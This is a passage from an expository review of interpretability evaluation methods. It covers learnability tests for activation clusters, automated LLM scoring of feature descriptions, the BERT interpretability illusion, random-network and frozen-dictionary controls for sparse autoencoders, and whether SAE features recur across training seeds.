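These high scores came from an easy version of the task, in which the wrong image was a random photograph from outside the cluster. Someone who has just seen ten dogs on grass can reject a picture of a teapot without knowing exactly what defines the cluster. When the wrong image came from the most similar cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, which means that people usually learned a cluster's general subject but not what separates it from similar clusters. The clusters can still be meaningful, because 3,000 clusters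 of images from 1,000 categories will often include two that show the same thing.

Learnability also can't show that a grouping is in the representation. Someone who has seen ten points from the top left quarter of the evenly filled square could place new points almost perfectly, even though k-means created that quarter. The test does rule out clusters whose members have nothing in common that people can see.

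### When a description helps

A description can work better than examples. In the least pure group of SeLa clusters, accuracy rose from 71.8% with ten images to 84.2% with a description written by a person. Many such clusters contain blurry or grainy pictures, and people don't easily guess from ten of them that poor quality is the common feature, which a description like "low quality photo" makes clear.

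For MoCo's least pure clusters, the order was reversed, with 89.8% for examples and 78.3% for human descriptions. People could see what these images shared but had trouble conveying it in a phrase. Each figure comes from only ten clusters, so the difference between the two networks may not hold in general.

Laina and colleagues also generated descriptions automatically. A captioning program wrote a caption for every image, and a second program chose the caption closest in meaning to the others in the cluster and furthest from the captions of other clusters. These descriptions worked nearly as well as the human ones for most clusters, but they could completely miss what the images had in common. One cluster seemed to be based on the texture of felt, and the program described it as a tennis ball. Another contained things with a black circle in them, and the program described it as a "cup of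 coffee". The captioning program had learned to name objects, so it named the most common object in the cluster.

The researchers also tested the descriptions on the network instead of people. They typed each description into an image search engine and had the network sort the resulting pictures. With SeLa's automatic descriptions, the network put only 7.9% of the pictures in the right cluster out of 3,000, though this is far above chance. On the clusters from the human tests, the figure was 12.6% for automatic descriptions and 18.4% for human ones. A description can therefore be good enough for people to choose between two images and still be a fairly poor predictor of how the network sorts pictures. Some of the misses must come from neighbouring clusters with the same subject.

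### Language models as judges

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features for a single layer, far too many for people to examine, so researchers usually use language models instead. One model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and writes a description. A second model, the scorer, reads the description and tries to predict where the feature is active in other passages. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three common versions of this scoring step.

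- *Simulation*: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active at each token (a word or piece of a word). The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.
- *Detection*: the scorer judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. The score is the chance that it rates a random active passage above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.
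- *Fuzzing*: the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The scale is the same as for detection.

Detection and fuzzing scores can disagree. If a feature is active only on the word "coffee" and its description is "passages about cafés", the description will score well on detection, because most passages that mention coffee could plausibly be about cafés. It will score poorly on fuzzing, because "table" and "waiter" fit the description as well as "coffee" does.

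*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the scores with human ratings. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the human ratings, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. Detection and fuzzing were also at least five times cheaper than simulation. A correlation of 0.69 is high enough to sort thousands of features into promising and unpromising ones, but the score for any particular feature can easily be wrong.

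A score depends on the whole procedure as well as on the feature. A coherent feature will score badly if the first model misses what its passages share, just as the captioning program missed the felt. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores, so results from studies with different pipelines are hard to compare. Variation between repeated scorings is less of a problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) rescored the same explanations on identical inputs and found that fewer than 10% of the token-level values matched exactly, but the two sets of values had a correlation of at least 0.995.

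They focus on a different weakness, which is that the test data can contain structural shortcuts. For example, if every passage is cut so that the most active token falls in the middle, a scorer could do well by always choosing the middle token, regardless of the description. A simple safeguard is to score each feature with another feature's description and see how much worse the result is. A score that passes this check still needs another control, because features from networks with random weights can also score highly.

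### Real sets and decoys

Another kind of test needs no description. A September 2026 experiment applied it to clusters of activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. The experimenter took vectors from layer 20 for about 25 million tokens of text, divided them into 64 clusters with k-means, and then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048.

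In each trial, a language model was given two sets of 20 short passages, with one token marked in each passage. The passages in the real set all came from one cluster, while the decoy set had one passage from each of 20 other clusters. The model had to pick the real set, so guessing would be right half the time. Over 500 trials for each size of clustering, it was right about 97% of the time. It was right only about 79% of the time when the sets came from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the same layer.

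With 500 trials, chance can't explain a gap of 18 points, but the comparison was unequal, as noted in the experiment's write-up. Each set contained the 20 strongest examples of its cluster or feature. With 64 clusters, there were about 161,000 candidates per cluster, so the judge saw roughly the top 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 features and a smaller pool of examples, which left about 39 candidates per feature, so the top 20 were about half of them. The SAE's sets therefore included many weakly active examples, which are often hard to interpret.

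The test used only the 20 vectors nearest each cluster's centre, which also explains why 64 clusters did nearly as well as 2,048. With 64 clusters, each holds one token in 64 on average and must be quite varied, but those 20 vectors can still be almost identical. The test shows that the middle of each cluster is coherent, but it leaves out nearly all of the cluster's members.

The judge can also succeed by noticing a single shared word. If the marked token is "in" in all 20 passages of one set and varies in the other, the answer is obvious. Several of the 2,048 clusters collected occurrences of "in", one after verbs and another in medical text. Tokens grouped by spelling alone, without the model's activations, would pass this test almost perfectly. A harder version would draw examples at random from the whole cluster and use decoys with the same marked word, so that the judge would have to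 notice, for example, the medical context.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored how interpretable a direction in a vision network is by taking the five images that activate it most strongly and using another vision network to measure how similar they are. The directions that k-means clustering found in an early layer scored higher than both single neurons and SAE features.

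Klindt and colleagues checked the similarity measure against an earlier $12,000 experiment in which people judged which images activate a neuron. The measure agreed with people fairly well in early layers and less well in later ones. The researchers' clusters outperformed single neurons by the most when similarity meant the same average colour, and by less when it meant the same kind of object. An index of how alike the top few examples look also favours k-means, because k-means groups similar vectors.

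### An illusion in BERT

The most important warning about such tests is that the top examples for a direction can share an obvious theme that is not the direction's meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the vector of 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a whole sentence. They called each number a neuron, ranked sentences by a neuron's value, and read the top ones.

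The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly had different things in common in different datasets, although the network was the same. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs, and researchers would normally name the neuron on that basis. In a collection of sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

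Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or chosen at random.

| Ten sentences from | Number of sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
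| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% |

People agreed on far fewer patterns in the random sets, so they weren't simply imagining them. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a direction is special. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

The cause is largely geometric. BERT places similar sentences near each other, and each of the four collections occupies its own region of the space. The furthest sentences in any direction will therefore often come from one neighbourhood and share a theme, but the theme changes from one collection to the next. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country might all belong to fishermen because they are in the same village. That wouldn't make "north" mean "fishing", since the ten northernmost houses in another country might all be ski lodges.

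A few unusual sentences made this worse. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of the Quora sentences supplied 48% of all top examples. Leaving out those sentences, or even the most distant 10%, did not remove the illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the explanation by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions that the annotators had found meaningful (0.026) than for the others (0.010). The difference was statistically significant, but both values are tiny on a scale that runs to 1. The result supports the explanation but does not show that neighbourhoods account for most of the patterns.

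Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's value and counted how often a given word occurred in each. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs did so in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but the words with the most such neurons were mainly common ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

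This supports interpreting clusters more than interpreting directions, because the theme of a neighbourhood is real and clustering is the right tool for finding such neighbourhoods. It is a mistake to treat the theme of one neighbourhood as the meaning of a whole direction, and anyone who treats a centroid as a direction can make the same mistake. Clusters also depend on the text. K-means can't find a cluster of historical events in a collection of questions about songs, and Dalvi and colleagues' clusters of news text might have had different boundaries in a collection of novels.

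### The coffee feature

SAE features may also be subject to this illusion. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. A language model had already written a description of each feature.

Some descriptions matched their features well. One feature in layer 18, "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose steadily over four groups of sentences that ranged from quantum physics to cappuccinos. But a feature in layer 29, described as "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin". It seems to respond to the letters "coff", and when the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about a casket at a funeral instead of a coffin. A "Morocco" feature also responded to other words containing "mor", and a feature for "exposure to hazards or influential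 experiences" responded just as readily to the exposure of a photograph.

An automated score could easily miss the coffins. Suppose a feature is equally active on "coffee" and "coffin", and the scorer predicts activity on "coffee" alone. If both words are rare in the text, the simulation score is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{coffee}}}{n_{\text{coffee}}+n_{\text{coffin}}}}.$$

If "coffee" occurs 99 times for every "coffin", the score is 0.995. In a collection of ghost stories where the two words are equally common, the score would be 0.71. The description is equally wrong in both cases, and only the text differs, as it did with neuron 221.

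Ronge and colleagues chose individual examples rather than sampling features at random, so their study can't show how common such errors are. They also note that the fault may lie in the description rather than the feature. "Words beginning with coff" might be an excellent description, and a model could reasonably track such words to spell them correctly. The remedy is to look for cases that would prove a description wrong. A supposed coffee feature can be tested on "coffin", which has a similar spelling, and on "tea", which has a related meaning.

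### Concepts without a name

Some of a model's distinctions, unlike "words beginning with coff", may have no short description in any human language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words for such concepts. They added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word. People could then use the word in ordinary instructions, for example to control the length of an answer. Their examples show that a new word can pick out something a model responds to, although people already had a word for length.

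Chess is a better place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs play it far better than any person. Schut and colleagues searched the representations of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, for concepts that were new compared with human games. They kept only those they could teach to another network. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, with AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new positions afterwards.

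This resembles the learnability test for images. Nobody had to name the concept, and the players' better moves showed that they had learned something. But there were only four players, and practice with any difficult positions might have helped them. A comparison group that studied strong but unrelated moves would show how much of the improvement came from the concepts.

If a cluster that people don't understand can be explained as "a concept people don't have yet", no result can count against the method. A cluster they understand counts as a success, and one they don't understand counts as alien and even more interesting. Ronge and colleagues cite a review according to which there is no principled reason why a model's features should be interpretable to people. That is a fair point, but it gives no reason to believe that a particular unintelligible cluster is more than noise.

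People's failure to learn a cluster doesn't prove that it is noise, either. People would probably fail to learn the clusters that group photographs by camera, for example. Anyone who thinks an unintelligible cluster marks a concept should therefore make a prediction that could turn out to be false, for example that new photographs from the same phone will fall in the same cluster, whatever they show.

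## Tests against random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its representations can still contain clusters and features that people recognise. If they score as well as those from a trained network, the score is not evidence that the trained network learned any concepts. Clusters of raw pixels matched handwritten digits fairly well because images of the same digit were already similar.

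*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper gives a similar example using a version of BERT with random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could tell positive sentences from negative ones better than guessing. It could do this because a word like "awful" enters the network as the same random vector every time. A probe on a trained network is therefore better compared with a probe on a random network than with guessing.

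Researchers have randomised the network under study to test whether a score depends on anything the network learned. They have also randomised the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to test whether the score depends on the directions the SAE learned.

### SAEs on random networks

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

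- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a copy with random weights, drawn so that each weight matrix kept the mean and variance it had after training
- a similar copy that kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that tokens have when they enter the first layer
- the trained model with fresh noise in place of a token's vector every time the token occurs.

The noise version shows how low the scores can go, because no word has a consistent vector in it.

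The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and used the same language model to describe the features and to score the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, and only the noise version stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones.

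The interpretation score also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active features per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, but their interpretation scores hardly changed.

### Why random networks have readable features

Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse and that random layers preserve this. Most words and topics are rare, so a short passage involves only a few of them. Suppose the vectors that enter a layer are sparse sums, $x=Dz$, and the layer multiplies them by a random matrix $W$. Then

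$$Wx=W(Dz)=(WD)z.$$

The code $z$ stays the same, and only the directions change, from $D$ to $WD$. An SAE that could find the features in $x$ can generally find them in $Wx$ too, unless $W$ makes some of the directions nearly identical.

Real layers also contain non-linear steps, so the equation is only a rough guide. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through small random networks with such steps, the outputs were easier to reconstruct sparsely than the inputs. Random layers may therefore add sparsity as well as preserve it, and the researchers do not settle which effect matters more.

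In one of their examples from the untrained model, a feature was active on the word "papers", whether it referred to abrasive, academic or vehicle papers. In a model with random weights throughout, a feature in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Tony Stark", "Starkville" and "Stark Raving Solutions". The language model described it as a feature for nouns naming people or entities with authority over something, which is as wrong as calling the "coff" feature a coffee feature.

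Single-word features may also explain why larger random networks scored better. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the representation had dimensions, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens. The larger SAE could give every token several features of its own, but the smaller one had to combine some tokens in a single feature, which makes that feature harder to describe.

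### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues expected trained networks to have more abstract features, so they also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over the different tokens in its top examples. A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise.

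High entropy has to be considered together with the interpretation score to indicate abstraction, because the noise version had high entropy in every layer. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that were active on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well. The average interpretation score didn't show this difference. The entropy result is preliminary, and a single-token feature can still be important, since a trained network has to represent individual words too.

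### Networks where the control works

Random networks don't always score well. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which the random versions of small models scored relatively low.

The gap between trained and random networks is much larger in chess. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a network that had learned to predict moves from game transcripts, and checked whether features corresponded to facts such as "there is a knight on f3". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well single features matched such facts and 0.85 for reconstructing the board from the most precise features. SAEs on a random network scored 0.11 and 0.01.

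Heap and colleagues point out that a rare word often has its own meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork (an attack on two pieces at once) needn't be rare. Another, simpler reason is probably that a transcript lists only moves, so the network has to compute where the pieces are, which random layers can't do.

Even in chess, some scores were misleading. SAEs on the trained network's layer 1 scored 0.52 at reconstructing the board, although probes found little information about the board there. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, and when the researchers left those squares out, the score fell to 0.01. Probes on a random network scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, which is partly predictable from the move number.

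A method that doesn't use an SAE also passed the test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of a language model's raw dimensions. In randomly initialised versions of Qwen and Gemma models, none of 175 candidates reached the threshold for a feature. In a random Mistral model, 11 candidates did, but a separate unsupervised search of the same network found only one feature, active on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". The experiment used only one random version of each model.

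### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data, where the true features are known. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them on average. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

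In the easier setting, every feature was equally common. Three SAE designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

The uniqueness guarantee based on overlap between directions would cover at most five active features in a dictionary of this size, but TopK's success shows that recovery is possible well beyond that limit. The other designs show that an SAE can account for two thirds of the variance even when almost all of its directions are wrong.

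In the more realistic setting, the most common features occurred about once in 16 data points and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. The most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity under that distribution, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the data without learning the rare features, which may be the ones a researcher is looking for.

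TopK's advantage may be fragile. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another synthetic test, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active features rose from 20 to 50. Korznikov and colleagues used features that occurred independently, unlike most features of language. When they repeated the comparison on artificial data with correlated features, TopK was again best but far from perfect.

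### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For real activations, nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones that had random parts. They used three baselines:

- *Frozen decoder*: the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate each one.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder's weights are random and never change, but the SAE learns the directions and the activation thresholds.
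- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and SAEs with 73,728 features, 160 of them active at a time. Interpretability is how accurately a language model predicts from a description whether a feature is active in a passage. Sparse probing is the accuracy of predicting a category, such as positive sentiment, from the single best feature. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK:

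| Version | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match full training, and their summary compares 0.87 with 0.90, 0.69 with 0.72 and 0.73 with 0.72. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The interpretability and editing scores came from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score came from the frozen decoder. The frozen decoder's directions also contained some information about the model, because the researchers drew them to match the overall spread of the real activations.

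### How much the frozen dictionaries learned

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline and also the least random. Suppose a true feature is at right angles to the starting direction of an SAE latent. Training can raise the latent's cosine with that feature from 0 to 0.6 while keeping its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance.

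Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out close alignment by luck, but not partial alignment through training. They also tried a stricter limit, keeping each direction within a cosine of 0.95 of its starting point, which allows a learned component of at most 0.31. The causal editing score fell to 0.68, compared with about 0.56 when the directions were completely fixed, so the small amount of movement seems to matter a good deal for editing. Even the completely fixed directions were paired with a trained encoder, so none of the baselines tests an SAE without learning.

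The editing score also has a high floor. It averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53 on that model, and 0.51 in a later layer of Gemma. The baselines came close in those two cases mainly because even the fully trained SAEs could hardly edit anything.

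Small gaps may matter too. An interpretability score of 0.87 instead of 0.90 means 13 errors in every 100 predictions instead of 10. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same SAE repeatedly to find the smallest reliable difference. It was 0.016 for automated interpretation and 0.035 for sparse probing with one feature, so the gap of 0.03 is probably real for interpretability but could be noise for probing. This is only a rough check because Chanin used a different SAE, and his thresholds don't cover differences between training runs.

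Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times for every test except interpretability. Across all models, layers and baselines, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing, 20 of 30 for causal editing and all 30 for explained variance. With three runs, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions perform equally well.

So "match" is too strong a word, but the results still cast doubt on the scores. If sparse probing measured how well an SAE had found the network's own features, an SAE with random, fixed directions should score far below a trained one, but it scored 0.69 against 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given category by chance. Chanin found worse problems with two other standard measures, which can fall as an SAE trains.

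None of this proves that the features of ordinary SAEs are meaningless. Two SAEs can score the same on an easy test even if one has much more meaningful features. Both Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues say that they are criticizing the evaluation, and that SAEs may still find meaningful features.

### Harder tests

Later work looked for tasks on which learned directions make a clear difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses SAE features to match terms, for example between two biomedical vocabularies. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one that also had 131,072 features. They had committed in advance to changing the paper's main claim if the random encoder did about as well on at least half of 16 comparisons.

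The random version of the SAE did clearly worse than the trained one, which led by 0.10 to 0.13 on the biomedical tasks, on a scale where 1 means that the right match always comes first. The random version also did worse than using the model's activations directly. The control wasn't perfectly matched, since 11% of the random features never became active on a sample of text, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

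*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also reports that dictionaries with frozen random parts do worse when a researcher can edit only a few features to produce a specific change in behaviour. This makes sense because a random dictionary can often combine many features into a useful direction but rarely has a single feature for it.

Another approach randomises the choice of features, leaving the network and dictionary unchanged. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), partly in answer to Heap and colleagues, compares features labelled with a concept against random sets of the same size from the same layers. If the random sets change the model's answers just as much, the labels add nothing.

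### Running the control on clusters

Studies of activation clusters have rarely used such controls. Partial exceptions include Lowe and colleagues' study, which used untrained image networks, and Shani and colleagues' study, which compared copies from different stages of training. The studies of word clusters in BERT and similar models reported results only for trained networks.

The lack of a test on a random BERT is a serious gap, because many clusters from a random network would look sensible. A BERT with random weights gives similar vectors to different occurrences of the same word, so k-means or Ward's rule could easily produce a cluster that contains only "percent". Under Dalvi and colleagues' 90% rule, that cluster would match the category of nouns. Without running the analysis on a random BERT, we can't tell how many of the 297 clusters that matched a part of speech would have appeared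 without training.

The control is cheap. A researcher would make, say, 19 random copies of the network, pass the same text through each, and cluster the same layer with the same method and K. The same labels or judges would then score every set of clusters. If $r$ of the $n$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

With 19 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. The size of the gap also matters, since a trained network could beat every random copy by a tiny margin. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing this kind of test a low bar.

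The type of randomness also has to suit the question. Keeping the trained embeddings shows what the later layers add to them. A partly trained copy shows when the clusters appear. Randomly rotating the activations is a useful control for methods that read individual dimensions, but it is useless for k-means. A rotation $R$ leaves all distances unchanged,

$$\|Rx-Ry\|=\|x-y\|,$$

so from the same starting points, k-means would return exactly the same clusters.

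A stricter test would cluster only the occurrences of one word, such as "bank", so that the word's own vector couldn't produce the groups. Random copies of the network might still separate some river banks from financial ones, because even random layers mix in information from nearby words like "river" and "loan". Tony Plate warned Elman about the same effect. Only the trained network's improvement over the random copies would be evidence that it had learned to tell the two meanings apart.

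## Whether the same features come back when the method is run again

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts training from random weights. A number called the *seed* determines these weights but has nothing to do with the network under study, so a dictionary that listed the network's own concepts should come out the same whatever the seed. Researchers can check this without labels or judges by training the SAE again with a different seed and comparing the dictionaries.

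### Matching two dictionaries

Because the order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, researchers match features between two dictionaries by calculating the cosine between every direction in one and every direction in the other. They can then pair each feature with its nearest neighbour, but this may give two features the same partner. To avoid this, they can use the Hungarian algorithm, which also matches clusters to labels, to find the one-to-one assignment with the largest total cosine.

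Suppose features A and B from one run have cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with feature X from another run, and cosines of 0.30 and 0.75 with feature Y. X is the nearest neighbour of both. The one-to-one assignment pairs A with X and B with Y because those cosines sum to 1.70, while the other pairing sums to 1.20.

Most studies count a pair as a match if its cosine is at least 0.7. This is a loose standard, since it accepts directions about 45 degrees apart. But chance can't explain such matches. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. Some studies add conditions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, also reports how many features match on both their decoder directions and the encoder weights that activate them. (Clusters are easier to compare, because adjusted mutual information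 works on the groupings from two k-means runs without any matching.)

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, 42% of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, about 30% were.

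Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features unique to one SAE. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would remain unique to one SAE however many were trained.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 for predicting where it was active. Its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Features that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but a single run can miss features that people would find meaningful.

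Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences between runs to training, which can settle on many solutions of similar quality. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs.

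### Which features recur

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the missing features matter, which an overlap of 30% or 42% doesn't show. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Roughly half of the features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and 8 to 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

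The 75% can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, since both estimate the share of features that would reappear in a second run. The 75% may be higher partly because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only the decoder directions. The models and dictionary sizes also differed.

The researchers then tested how removing stable and unstable features affected the reconstruction. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, but removing a quarter as many stable ones made it much worse. The pattern was the same when they put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

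Automatically generated descriptions suggest that many unstable features are active on fragments of words, such as "wr" or "Tro" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features, but only 11.3% of those of stable features. Stable features more often had descriptions such as "the phrase 'so as to'" or "reflexive pronouns". GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy, though on only 100 test cases.

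These features may fail to recur because they are rare and have small effects, so they barely change the training loss, and the loss does little to fix their directions. This is more likely than a lack of examples, which probably isn't the main reason. A billion-token training run contains 1.8 million examples of a feature active on 0.18% of tokens, and when training was extended to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

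Repeatability also helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretation scores failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but descriptions of the features could still score highly. The stable features of the trained model therefore depend on something it learned.

### Agreement that comes from the method

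The design of the SAE changes how often features recur. These are some of the results for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE design | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The design with the penalty was by far the most stable but explained the least variance. JumpReLU was more stable than TopK at the same explained variance, but TopK recovered many more of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Although the two experiments used different data, together they suggest that the most repeatable method may not be the most accurate. A method could even be perfectly repeatable without discovering anything, for example by always returning the network's raw dimensions.

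Runs can also agree because they didn't start independently. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that the archetypal SAE, a design known for its stability, was stable because its runs shared a k-means starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same seed. This may have helped another team match features between neighbouring layers in that collection.

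Brzozowski and Chung propose tying each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction. This constraint made separate runs agree more and improved reconstruction. The result is promising, but any constraint that leaves fewer solutions can increase agreement, even if the remaining solutions are no closer to the network's own features.

"Stability" can mean agreement between runs, but in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) it measures whether the directions within one dictionary are distinct enough to tell apart.

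### The same plane with different axes

Two runs can find the same structure without sharing any features. Suppose a network represents the time of day mentioned in a sentence as a point on a circle, like a 24-hour clock face, and all times are equally common. An SAE with non-negative coefficients can describe every point with three directions in the circle's plane, 120 degrees apart, using at most two at a time.

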